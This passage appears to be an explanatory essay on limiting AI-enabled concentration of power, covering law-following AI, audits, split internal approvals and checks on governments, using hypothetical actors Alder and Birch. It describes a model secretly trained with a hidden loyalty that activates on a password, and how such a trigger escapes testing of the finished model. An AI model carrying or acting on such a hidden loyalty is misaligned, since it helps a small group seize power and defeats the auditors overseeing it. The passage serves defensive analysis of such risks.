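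Dean Ball, who works on concentrated power at OpenAI, writes in his own name in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) that no actor or small group should be able to dominate the rest. He adds that a world where any individual can easily harm thousands of people has not found the right balance either. He compares a good balance to the solar system, which has a centre but is not a single mass.

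### Rules for the leader and its AI

The third response lets an actor lead but limits what it can do with its AI. Cotra would require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Companies would also need internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train a model to do something different.

This would block some of the coups described earlier. If Alder's AI refused to help its chief executive break the law, the chief executive could not simply order it to attack the government. Alder would still have more AI labour than everyone else and could use it for anything lawful, including lobbying to change the law.

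An outside auditor would have to check that the AI had no other loyalty. Testing the finished model would not be enough, because a hidden loyalty might be set to become active only when someone typed a password of 12 random letters. There are about 95 quadrillion such passwords, and an auditor who tried a million every second would need about 3,000 years to try them all. Auditors would therefore need records of the training data and of every change to the training process, to look for the moment when someone added the loyalty.

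AIs doing research could produce far more of these records than people could read, so auditors would need AI nearly as good as the leader's to check them. Audits are therefore more useful for stopping an actor from misusing a modest lead than for controlling one that already has more capability than everyone else combined.

Companies could also divide power internally. Suppose any change to a model's loyalties needs approval from three people, each with a 10% chance of going along with a plot. If they decide independently, the chance that all three go along is one in a thousand. If the chief executive appoints all three and can dismiss them, the chance could be much closer to one in ten. An outside body could appoint at least one of them to make their decisions more independent.

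The main objection to all these rules is that a sufficiently powerful leader could ignore them. Ball quotes James Madison, who doubted that "parchment barriers" could restrain people who want power. In Ball's reading, the founders of the United States relied on setting one ambitious group against another. If Alder has more AI capability than everyone else combined, there may be no rival strong enough to restrain it.

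Supporters of law-following AI can reply that it is more than a written rule, because the AI itself would refuse illegal orders. That gives governments a reason to impose the requirement early, before a company has AI that could help it resist. The company could still retrain the model later, so regulators would have to keep watching the company and be able to stop it.

### Who binds a government that leads?

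A government is harder to bind than a company because it can change the law. AI that obeys the law would stop a president from ordering troops to arrest the opposition. But if the president's party passed a law that allowed the arrests, the same AI would help carry them out, unless a court struck down the law and the AI accepted the ruling.

Ball thinks concentrated power is the most serious long-run risk, and warns that people could lose their power even if they still voted. One of his principles is that any high-stakes AI action that affects other people's safety or property must be traceable to a responsible person or organisation. This would help a court find out who gave an illegal order, which would matter only if the court could still enforce its decision.

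A country could divide control of its AI the way it divides political power. Changing whom the army's AI obeys might require approval from both the legislature and a court. Different branches could use AI from different companies, so that nobody could corrupt all of it at once. These safeguards would slow the government in a real emergency, which is often when leaders ask for extra powers. The country could allow exceptions that expire automatically, though a ruler with an obedient army might refuse to give them up.

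None of this would reassure people in other countries. A democracy's laws usually protect its own citizens much better than they protect foreigners, and its AI could obey those laws while coercing Birch. A treaty could forbid such coercion, but Birch would need some way to respond if the leader broke it, such as its missiles, its own AI, or allies with enough AI to help.
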